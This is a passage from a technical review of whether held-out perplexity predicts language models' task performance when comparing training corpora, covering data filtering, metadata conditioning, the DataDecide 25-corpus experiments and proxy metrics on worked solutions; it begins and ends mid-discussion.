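Lourie and colleagues limit their method to research that keeps the data fixed, because changing the corpus breaks the correspondence that lets pretraining loss indicate task performance. They write that research on data "likely requires different techniques". Their own experiments used only one corpus, and the main evidence for this limit comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose curves moved whenever they replaced the corpus with a clearly different one. *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites that work to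 support the view that the correspondence survives a change of tokenizer, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a moderate shift.

Loss can still be used to compare corpora, but there is good evidence that models trained on different corpora don't always share one curve relating general-text loss to ability. The test-to-test method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues doesn't assume a shared curve. It measures loss on the task's own answers and fits a separate curve for each corpus. The method requires several training runs on every candidate corpus, and its noisy results on MMLU show that it can still fail.

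### Long context as a counterexample

Lourie and colleagues also assume that models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal ability. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, found a clear exception when they tested how well models use long documents. They trained 26 transformers of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, with the same data, data order, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. They then trained each model on another 10 billion tokens in sequences of about 64,000 tokens, a step called context extension.

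The models differed mainly in four features that developers of recent models have chosen in different ways:

- **Normalisation:** where the normalisation layers go, and whether the model also normalises the values it uses to calculate attention.
- **Grouped-query attention:** whether several attention heads share one set of stored keys and values, which saves memory.
- **Sliding windows:** whether three of every four layers can look back only 4,096 tokens.
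- **Pretraining length:** whether training sequences before the extension contain 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

After the extension, scores on HELMET, a collection of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. The team then tested how much of this variation different measurements could explain.

| Predictor of the HELMET score | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Number of potentially harmful design choices | 0.67 |
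| Perplexity on WikiText, the best of 11 texts | 0.39 |
| HELMET score at 8,000 tokens before the extension | 0.32 |
| Pretraining loss | 0.29 |
| Average answer loss on 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Loss during the extension | 0.06 |

The number of design choices that reduce long-context ability predicted the scores far better than any loss did. Each choice usually did little harm alone, but some combinations did much more. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it.

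The models had similar losses before the extension, and a narrow range of losses tends to lower a correlation. But if loss corresponded to ability, models with similar losses should also have similar abilities. Random variation doesn't explain the result either, because long-context scores changed by at most 17% of the full range in four pairs of runs that differed only in their initial weights.

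More training on long sequences did not remove the differences. The team trained three of the architectures on 1, 10 and 50 billion more tokens. Even after 50 billion, the worst scored lower than the Llama 3 architecture did after 1 billion.

Average loss is a poor guide to long-context ability because a model can predict most tokens from the text just before them. The few tokens that depend on something thousands of words earlier have little effect on the average, so a model can predict them badly and still have a good perplexity. Bertsch and colleagues also measured LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only the tokens that need distant context, and found that it agreed closely with the long-context benchmarks.

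These results show that the correspondence does not hold in general, even with the data held fixed. It may still hold for short multiple-choice questions, the tasks that Mayilvahanan et al. and Lourie et al. tested. The warning about research on data also still applies, since the long-context experiments did not vary the corpus.

Researchers who compare corpora usually keep the architecture the same, so these design choices would not normally favour one corpus over another. But differences between the corpora could have a similar effect that average loss misses. A corpus with many long, connected documents might teach a model to use distant text better than a corpus of short web pages would, with little effect on perplexity. Bertsch and colleagues used the same data for every model, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

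## When filtering raises perplexity and task scores together

Corpora from different sources differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why perplexity and task scores rank them differently. Filtering allows a cleaner comparison because both corpora come from one source. Researchers keep only some of its documents, then train the same model on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. In several such experiments, the model trained on filtered text had better task scores but higher perplexity on held-out text from the original source.

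### Pruning by perplexity

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used a small model to choose training documents for larger ones. They applied the method to the Pile and to Dolma, which is 81% web pages. It has five steps:

1. Split the corpus at random into two parts.
2. Train a reference model of 125 million parameters on the first part.
3. Measure the reference model's perplexity on every document in the second part.
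4. Rank these documents by perplexity and keep the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking.
5. Train the final model from random weights on the documents that remain.

The perplexity in step 3 is only a tool for choosing training text. It is separate from the held-out perplexity of the final model.

Keeping the highest-perplexity half of the Pile and the middle half of Dolma worked best. The final models had 1 or 3 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whether or not the data was pruned. The team rescaled each model's accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, then averaged the scores. On a task with four options, for example, an accuracy of 40% becomes a score of 20.

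| Corpus and model size | Perplexity, unpruned | Perplexity, pruned | Task average, unpruned | Task average, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 1B | 7.83 | 8.51 | 13.73 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, 1B | 13.53 | 14.33 | 13.84 | 15.35 |
| The Pile, 3B | – | – | 18.63 | 20.67 |
| Dolma, 3B | – | – | 19.20 | 19.79 |

Ankner and colleagues found that pruning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's task score by up to 2.04 points, on the Pile (up to 1.35 in an earlier version of the paper). They give perplexity only for the smaller models, measured on a held-out sample of the unpruned corpus. Pruning raised perplexity by 9% on the Pile and 6% on Dolma, so a researcher choosing by perplexity would have picked the unpruned corpus both times, even though it led to lower task scores.

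### Why perplexity on the original text rises

The test sample still contains the kinds of documents that pruning removes. In the Pile, pruning nearly doubled the share of two large web collections and cut the shares of PubMed Central, ArXiv and GitHub by at least two-thirds. Code and scientific papers follow regular patterns, and in the 2020 experiment the model trained on the Pile had some of its lowest losses per byte on them. A filter that keeps the least predictable documents therefore discards much of this text.

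An invented example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose half of the test text is of a kind the filter removes and the other half is of a kind it keeps. The table gives losses in nats per token.

| Training text | Loss on the removed kind | Loss on the kept kind | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Filtered | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 13.5 |

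The model trained on the filtered corpus has higher perplexity but is better at predicting the kind of text that the filter keeps. If the tasks depend mainly on that kind of text, this model will probably score higher on them.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect perplexity to rise. Suppose that the test text follows a distribution *P* and that a model has learned the distribution of its training text, *Q*, perfectly. Its expected loss on the test text is

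$$H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the test text, which no model can get below. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from having learned *Q* instead of *P*, and it is zero only when the two are the same. With perfect learning, no filter could lower the loss on unfiltered text. Real models learn imperfectly from limited text, so a filter might lower it.

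The task results suggest that pruning raised the proportion of useful text. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the pruned Pile needed 1.45 times fewer steps to match the final score of one trained on the full Pile. Pruning still helped when the remaining text was so small that training took up to four passes over it. Training the smaller models for five times as long reduced the gain from 1.89 to 1.74 points on the Pile and from 1.51 to 0.84 on Dolma.

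Some of the rise in perplexity may reflect a loss of ability. Scores on symbolic problem solving fell in all four comparisons, with the sharpest drop, from 4.9 to 2.9, for the larger model on the Pile. Gains in language understanding, world knowledge and common sense outweighed these losses in the average. The higher perplexity could have been a useful warning to a developer who wanted a model for code or mathematics.

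### Filtering towards a reference set

If the problem is unhelpful text in the original corpus, one possible fix is to measure perplexity on trusted, high-quality text instead. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* for classifier-based quality filtering, the method used to build DCLM. Like CC-100's filter, this method uses a trusted text, here called the reference set, to assess web pages.

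The team converted each document into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its content. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the reference set from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, then kept the web documents that the classifier rated most like the reference set. They did this for several reference sets and levels of strictness, and trained models of 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens without repeating any data.

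Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. When the reference set was OpenWebMath, which contains mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the strictest setting, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised. Loss on the reference set first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter, except when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself. With OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, and KnowledgePile, a set of knowledge-rich web text, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the reference set than no filtering.

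This happens because the classifier does not simply look for typical reference documents. An ideal classifier gives document *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities measure how common such a document is in the reference set and on the web. The score is high when the first is much larger than the second, as these invented numbers show.

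| Document | Probability in the reference set | Probability on the web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |

Document A is five times as typical of the reference set, but the classifier scores B higher because B is so rare on the web. A strict filter therefore over-represents the parts of the reference set that least resemble ordinary web pages, at the expense of the rest.

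Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, loss fell on the highest-scoring group but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring groups were closer to ARC-Easy in content. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy score, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the full set did not.

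The classifier can also learn irrelevant features. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web documents, and the classifier trained on them learned to favour short documents. Such a filter can make the training text less like the reference set in ways that have little to do with quality.

The team compared classifier filtering with importance sampling, which selects web text in proportions that match the reference set as a whole. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than classifier filtering did, but also lower task accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, importance sampling improved both loss and accuracy. Perplexity may therefore be a poor guide to task accuracy, even on carefully chosen text, unless the text closely resembles the task.

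### When perplexity and accuracy improve together

A different kind of filter lowered perplexity on many texts and raised task scores. *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) started with Common Crawl pages from which simpler methods had already removed most copies, but some repetitive groups remained, such as shoe advertisements generated from a single template. D4 represents each document as a vector, groups similar documents and removes near-duplicates in meaning. It then regroups the remaining documents and discards the most typical ones in each group, which leaves a more varied corpus.

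The team compared D4 with random selection at equal numbers of training tokens. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, they kept about a quarter of the available documents. The model matched the random-selection baseline's final perplexity in about 20% fewer steps, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was about 2% higher. But the perplexity results depended on the test text.

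| Test text | Effect of D4 on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Books, subtitles, Wikipedia, Reddit and other text outside the web samples | Better on average |
| Instructions with answers, covering more than 1,500 tasks | Better |
| C4, Common Crawl and held-out text from the training corpus | Worse, though light filtering did little harm on Common Crawl |

D4 raised perplexity on web text, the source it filtered. Ankner and colleagues, who tested only on held-out samples of the corpora they had pruned, also found that perplexity rose. Tirumala and colleagues found D4's improvement because they also tested on other kinds of text.

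They also had direct evidence of why the web results worsened. For each C4 test document, they found the most similar document in the unfiltered training text. The test documents with the closest matches had the lowest perplexity before filtering and the largest increases afterwards. Much of the baseline's advantage on C4 therefore came from easy documents that closely resembled its training text.

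Perplexity on the instruction set was the most useful predictor. Among models of 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in selection method and random seed, those with lower perplexity on instructions and answers tended to have higher task accuracy. Models with lower perplexity on the web samples tended to have slightly lower accuracy. The instruction measure is close to answer likelihood, but it also covers the text of the questions, and its examples come from many tasks rather than from the benchmark.

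*Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) describes a smaller experiment in which pruning also lowered perplexity on text from another source. Models of 125 million parameters were trained on C4 and tested on One Billion Words. Perplexity-based pruning of 40% of the training text lowered perplexity from 90.2 to 84.2. Removing the same amount at random raised it to 93.7, so the improvement did not come merely from using less text.

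Filtering can lower perplexity even on text from the original source. *When Less is More* (2023), an earlier study of perplexity-based pruning on Common Crawl, found that the best pruned models had lower perplexity than a model trained without pruning. Larger reference models chose better text by this measure, and the best final perplexity was 2.2% lower with a reference model of 52 billion parameters than with one of 124 million. Ankner and colleagues judged their models by task performance and found that pruning with a small reference model was enough to improve a much larger model.

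The results probably differ because some filters remove noise, while others remove readable text of a different kind. Nait Saada and colleagues simulated noise by scrambling the words in different shares of their training documents. Models trained on less-scrambled corpora usually had a lower loss even on corpora with more scrambling, because they had more ordinary text to learn from. The exception was training on no scrambled text, which left a model unprepared for scrambled documents. When they compared corpora filtered to different degrees by a quality classifier, they found no consistent advantage for the supposedly cleaner text.

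### Adding web addresses

Annotating documents, rather than filtering them, can also change task scores without a matching change in perplexity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that places the domain name of each document's source, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the model also works without domain names. The training loss counts only the document's own tokens.

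The team trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on DCLM and averaged their scores on ten tasks.

| Training | Tokens | Perplexity | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160B | 13.2 | 55.7% |
| Further filtering of DCLM | 160B | 13.3 | 56.0% |
| MeCo | 160B | 13.3 | 56.7% |
| Standard | 240B | 12.9 | 56.7% |

The standard model trained on 240 billion tokens had the same average task score as the MeCo model, but its perplexity was 3% lower. That difference is larger than the reduction in perplexity the standard model gained from 80 billion extra tokens. MeCo matched the task gain from those tokens without improving perplexity.

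The team ran each setting in full only once. To check for noise, they repeated the last 10% of standard training on three different sets of documents, and the average score varied by only 0.1 points. That figure does not include variation from the first 90% of training, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

A shift in distribution explains the filtering results but not MeCo's, because MeCo's documents come from the same corpus. The meaning of the addresses does not seem to matter either, since replacing each one with a random string gave the same average score. This suggests that the benefit comes from marking which documents belong together. The MeCo paper suggests that this may help the model learn more from useful sources or represent different kinds of text more clearly.

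Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, did not reproduce MeCo's gain when they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. With five examples in the prompt, MeCo and standard training both averaged 46.7%. Adding full web addresses to 90% of documents throughout training raised that average to 47.8%, but without examples the gain was only 0.2 points. Differences in data, models or evaluation software may explain why MeCo did not help here.

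Their models also had lower training perplexity with web addresses, but the addresses were part of the context for predicting the text. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model can copy words from an address when they appear again in the document, which would lower training loss without necessarily teaching the model anything useful. Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because adding only the opening "https://", which contains no words to copy, also lowered training loss. This addition did not improve task scores.

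An experiment with artificial languages shows that annotating training data can change a model's abilities without changing its average loss. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from 32 combinations of grammar rules. They trained some models with labels that identified part or all of the combination, and others without labels. The models' losses did not differ significantly when the team tested them without labels.

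The models' ability to complete a sentence correctly depended on the length of the prompt. Given the first five tokens, the model trained without labels wrote a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained with labels for three of the five levels of rules. Given 25 tokens, the model trained with labels did better, at 88% compared with 82%. Training with labels had made the model worse at working out the grammar from a short prompt, but it completed sentences more accurately when it had enough text to work the grammar out.

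## Ranking 25 corpora with small models

An experiment with three, five or six corpora can show that choosing by perplexity sometimes gives the wrong one, but not how often. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora, which form 300 pairs, to test whether small models can predict which corpora will give larger models the best task scores. The predictions were usually right, and on many tasks they improved when the team measured the probability assigned to the benchmark's answers rather than the models' accuracy. Later studies got better predictions with other measures of how well a model predicts text about the task, but did not test held-out perplexity on general text.

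### The corpora and the models

Many of the 25 corpora are variants of one another, which lets researchers see the effect of removing a source or tightening a filter.

| Group | Corpora | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 7 | The original and six further filterings |
| Dolma 1.7 | 5 | The full corpus, or the corpus without code, code and mathematics, Reddit, or Flan (instructions with answers) |
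| RefinedWeb plus Dolma's web pages | 5 | No extra filter, or one of four quality filters |
| Mixtures of DCLM and Dolma | 3 | 25%, 50% or 75% DCLM |
| Other corpora | 5 | C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-Pro and an extended Dolma 1.6 |

The team trained models of 14 sizes from scratch on each corpus. Models of the same size had the same learning rate and batch size on every corpus. The team trained each combination of corpus and size with three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, for a total of 1,050 models. Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. This is five times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute, but developers often train for this long because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards.

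Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Because the token budget grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a hundredth of the compute to train.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of the compute for a 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| 4M | 0.4B | 0.001% |
| 10M | 1B | 0.008% |
| 90M | 9.8B | 0.8% |
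| 150M | 15B | 1.9% |
| 530M | 53B | 24% |
| 1B | 100B | 100% |

The target was accuracy at one billion parameters on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over the three seeds. The benchmarks were in the cloze format and included MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, BoolQ and both ARC sets.

### How often small models pick the better corpus

Ranking the corpora by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly. Training one such model on each of the 25 corpora takes about half the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

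Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. It made little difference whether the team used that compute to train a small model fully or a larger one partly.

Some tasks were much easier to predict than others. On ARC Easy, small models gave useful predictions with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, three tests of everyday reasoning, gave little information until the models reached a certain size. On BoolQ, the only predictions of the final ranking that were better than guessing came from partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves.

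Ranking models at one size cannot foresee a crossover, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. A scaling law might, because it follows each corpus's trend across several sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tested eight versions. Their standard one has two steps:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{accuracy}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b.$$

The first formula predicts the loss *L* on the benchmark's answers from the training compute *C*, and the second converts that loss to accuracy. Researchers fit the other constants separately for each corpus, extend the curves to the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model, and choose the corpus with the highest predicted accuracy.

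None of the eight versions made better decisions than ranking the corpora at one model size with the same compute. The standard version's predictions were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and the most accurate version's by 2.6. These errors are large given that the corpora's scores are often close together. The trends often crossed, but the team found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Since ranking at one size was right 80% of the time, crossovers probably reversed relatively few pairs.

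### Seed noise and close contests

Even a perfect predictor would disagree with some of the measured results, because the billion-parameter scores are noisy. The largest standard deviations between seeds are about 2 points. Averaging three runs reduces them to about 1.2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.6. With that much noise, if one corpus is truly 1 point better on a task, the averages will put the pair in the wrong order about 27% of the time, compared with 36% for one run per corpus.

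Averaging ten tasks removes some of this noise, but the gaps between corpora are small. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, reanalysed the released scores and found that the best and worst corpora differ by 7.6 points in average accuracy. If the 25 corpora were spread evenly across that range, adjacent ones would be about 0.3 points apart.

Decision accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, whether the two corpora are nearly tied or 7 points apart. Suppose a predictor puts the worst corpus first but ranks the other 24 correctly. It gets 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92%, but a developer who picks its top-ranked corpus will get the worst one. In Viola's analysis, decision accuracy did not exceed 89% at any of the 13 smaller sizes, and the top-ranked corpus was within 1 point of the true best at only four of them.

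A developer may therefore do better to test several of the highest-ranked corpora at a larger scale than to rely on the one that ranks first with small models.

Repeating large runs to measure noise takes a lot of compute. To find a method that needs less, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more billion-parameter models for *Signal and Noise*, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Both kinds of variation were closely related to the fluctuation between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so researchers can estimate the noise on a benchmark from checkpoints they already have.

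The team compared this noise with the signal, the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained on different corpora. They divided both by the average score so that they could compare benchmarks with different scales:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{(\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score})/\text{mean score}}{\text{standard deviation of last checkpoints}/\text{mean score}}.$$

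Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio had higher decision accuracy (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. A wide spread of scores is of little use if each score varies just as much between checkpoints.

This suggests some improvements that take little extra compute. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3% when the predictions came from 60-million-parameter models. On MMLU, using only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points compared with using all of them. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

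### Answer likelihood when accuracy is at chance

The choice of measure can make a larger difference. Suppose two very small models, trained on corpora A and B, each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and score 25.4% and 24.9%. Guessing alone gives each score a standard error of 1.4 points, so the difference means nothing. Now suppose their average losses on the correct answers are 1.30 and 1.36 nats per byte, and that the gap between the models varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average gap is only 0.016, so a gap of 0.06 is clear evidence that the model trained on A finds the correct answers more likely. (These numbers are invented.)

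Besides accuracy and answer likelihood, which they call correct probability, Magnusson and colleagues tested three other ways of scoring the small models, always with accuracy at one billion parameters as the target:

- **Total probability:** the average combined probability of all the options, right and wrong.
- **Normalised probability:** the correct answer's share of that total.
- **Margin:** how far the correct answer's probability is above that of the most probable wrong answer.

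For most of the small model sizes, correct probability and total probability predicted at least as well as any other measure, and on five of the ten tasks they did better than accuracy. With such measures, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks using 0.01% of the target compute, about what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model. On the programming benchmarks, the accuracy of small models was no better a predictor than guessing.

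Total probability counts wrong answers as much as right ones, but a high total may still show that the corpus covered the subject. If it did, a larger model trained on the same corpus may learn enough to choose the right answer.

This advantage fades as models grow. When the small models used more than about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy and the measures that penalise probability on wrong answers tended to overtake the other two. At that scale, a model's ability to pick the right option is more informative than its exposure to the subject.

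Heineman and colleagues extended the comparison to 30 benchmarks, using bits per byte of the correct answers. On 90% of the benchmarks, this measure gave higher decision accuracy than the usual score when models with 150 million parameters were used to predict how the corpora would rank at one billion.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
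| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The gains are probably smaller for a developer who cares about accuracy. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure ranking both the small and the large models, so the right-hand column appears to show how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. The difference between predicting accuracy and predicting the same measure matters most for mathematics. In *DataDecide*, answer likelihood in small models predicted hardly anything about accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks at one billion parameters, but it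 predicted answer likelihood at that size for more than 80% of pairs.

*Signal and Noise* sometimes calls its measure perplexity, but computes it only on the correct answers, not on general text. Training on a corpus full of school science pages could raise the probability a model gives to "breathing mask" as the answer to a question about mold spores, while making the model worse at predicting code, Reddit posts and court opinions. The success of answer likelihood is therefore good evidence for measuring loss on text from the task, but little evidence either way about loss on a broad sample of documents.

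### Loss on worked solutions

A benchmark's answer may be only a letter or a number, which gives a small model little to predict. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) instead measured loss on step-by-step solutions written by GPT-4o, a much more capable model. These solutions look more like ordinary text, and on five reasoning benchmarks, a billion-parameter model's average loss was 74.7% lower on them than on the benchmarks' own answers.

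Their method, rBridge, gives more weight to the tokens that the stronger model was confident about:

$$\text{rBridge} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(t_i)\;\frac{c_i - \min c}{\max c - \min c}.$$

Here *p*(*tᵢ*) is the small model's probability for token *i* of the solution, and *cᵢ* is the stronger model's probability for the same piece of text. Suppose a solution has three tokens, with confidences of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.20, and the small model's losses on them are 2, 5 and 4 nats. The weights are 1, 0.51 and 0, so the score is (2 + 2.53 + 0) / 3, or 1.51, compared with an ordinary average loss of 3.67. The weighting is meant to emphasise steps that matter to the solution over formatting and arbitrary word choices.

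Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on the 25 corpora, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. It reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% and needed between 100 and 733 times less compute than the five older measures (accuracy and the four probability measures from *DataDecide*) to make equally good decisions. The 80.8% is an average over only two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80% that 150-million-parameter models achieved on all ten.

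Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, then tested a larger set of measures on worked solutions, this time with all ten benchmarks as the target. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, wrote the solutions. The team calculated ten statistics at each token, including the loss, the rank of the correct token among the model's guesses and how evenly the model spread its probability. They combined each statistic with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 measures:

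$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where *mₜ* is the statistic at token *t* and *wₜ* is its weight.

The best measure for ranking the 25 corpora was frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy. For this measure, *mₜ* is 1 if the solution's next token is among the model's five most probable guesses and 0 otherwise, and *wₜ* is the token's frequency. If a solution has four tokens with frequencies of 5%, 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%, and only the first two are among the model's top five guesses, the score is 5.4 / 5.7, or 95%. Giving common tokens much more weight may suit tiny models, which can predict few rare tokens whatever corpus they learned from.

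This measure reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about 0.001% of the target compute, roughly the amount needed to train a 4-million-parameter model. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. The new measure also beat rBridge, previously the best method on these corpora, at almost every compute level where the two could be compared. Unlike rBridge, it doesn't need the stronger model's probabilities, only the text of a solution, so researchers could use solutions written by people.

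Patel and colleagues suggest that a model too small to solve a problem can still follow a solution, and that some corpora prepare it to do this better than others. But they picked the best of the 80 measures after seeing the results, so its score is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new corpora. In a separate experiment, the single measure that turned out best had a correlation of 0.62 with task scores, while measures chosen using other tasks and a sample of the models averaged 0.54.

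### The missing test of general-text perplexity

No published study discussed here reports the decision accuracy of held-out perplexity on general text for these 25 corpora. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora only by benchmark results and answer probabilities, and Heineman and colleagues used loss on correct answers. Koh and colleagues compared rBridge with five alternatives, none of which was general-text perplexity. Patel and colleagues compared their measures only with rBridge and benchmark accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho used loss on C4 for models from *DataDecide* to study the curves relating loss to accuracy, but they did not count how often the corpus with the lower loss gives better scores.

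Such a test would need no new pretraining, because the models are public. Researchers could measure the perplexity of the 75 models with a billion parameters on each Paloma text, average the three seeds for each corpus, and count how many of the 300 pairs of corpora are ranked correctly by perplexity on that text. They could then repeat the test with small models to see whether perplexity also works as an early predictor.

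Results from 25 corpora would be much more informative than Paloma's results from six. Two unrelated rankings of 25 items have a Spearman correlation stronger than about 0.4, in either direction, only 5% of the time. For six items, the same threshold is 0.886. Because the corpora within each group are similar, the evidence would still be weaker than 25 dissimilar corpora would provide.

Patel and colleagues write that loss on generic text is a poor guide to task performance, but they tested a different set of models. Their 18 reasoning models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and were built from six model families with six kinds of further training. Across these models, loss on 10 million tokens of FineWeb had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36 with scores on six difficult benchmarks, including competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The average was 0.81 for a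 combination of their 80 measures.

The models behind the figure of 0.36 differ in size, architecture and training after pretraining as well as in their data, so the correlation does not estimate how well perplexity ranks corpora in a size-matched comparison. Further training on reasoning can raise scores on mathematics problems without making a model better at predicting web pages, which would weaken the correlation even if perplexity had ranked the pretraining corpora well.

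rBridge was the best method for ranking the 25 corpora, but its correlation on the 18 reasoning models was only 0.33, slightly lower than that of FineWeb loss. A method that does poorly on models of mixed origin may therefore still predict well when only the corpus varies.

### One billion parameters and multiple-choice tasks

The largest models used to compare the 25 corpora have one billion parameters, which is far smaller than the models most developers want to build. The best corpus at that size might not be the best at 70 billion parameters, for instance if large models can learn more from difficult text than small ones can. All the runs also use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so they do not show whether the ranking would hold for much shorter or longer training.

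Nearly all the results concern multiple-choice questions, which the team chose because billion-parameter models can make progress on them. The results include no tests of long documents, open-ended writing or multi-step work with tools. Koh and colleagues did not use harder benchmarks such as MATH500 to rank the 25 corpora because scores from models of this size were too noisy. Patel and colleagues did test difficult reasoning, but only on the 18 finished models, so they have not shown that their measures can be used to choose a pretraining corpus for such reasoning.

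Koh and colleagues provide a little evidence about larger models. They fitted curves relating a billion-parameter model's rBridge score to the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus, then applied those curves to a second corpus. Each corpus supplied one trillion training tokens. The predictions ranked the two corpora correctly on all five benchmarks tested, including GSM8K and MATH500. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted accuracy for the second corpus was 54.3%, but the true figure was 44.6%. The ranking was correct there only because the first corpus was far ahead, at 60.4%, and an error that large could easily reverse the order of a closer pair.

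## What equal token counts leave unequal

In the 25-corpus comparison, all models of the same size had the same learning rate and batch size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that shared settings can favour one corpus over another, because different corpora work best with different settings. Corpora with equal token counts can also contain different amounts of text, and the better corpus at one training budget may not be better at a larger one.

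### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version with stricter limits on repeated phrases. For example, DCLM allows repeated ten-word sequences to make up to 10% of a document's characters, while the stricter version allows up to 3%.

The team used two similar learning rates, both typical for a model of this size. At the lower rate, the original DCLM gave lower loss on the Pile's held-out text and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Perplexity and task scores gave the same ranking at each rate, so checking one against the other would not have revealed that the ranking depended on the learning rate.

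A simplified calculation for one training step shows how this can happen. With a learning rate of *η*, the validation loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta a + \frac{\eta^2}{2} b.$$

Here *a* measures how closely the step that lowers training loss matches the one that would lower validation loss, and *b* measures how sharply the validation loss curves in that direction. The numbers below are invented.

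| | *a* | *b* | Change in loss at *η* = 0.0001 | Change in loss at *η* = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 10 | 20,000 | −0.00090 | −0.00210 |
| Corpus B | 9 | 10,000 | −0.00085 | −0.00225 |

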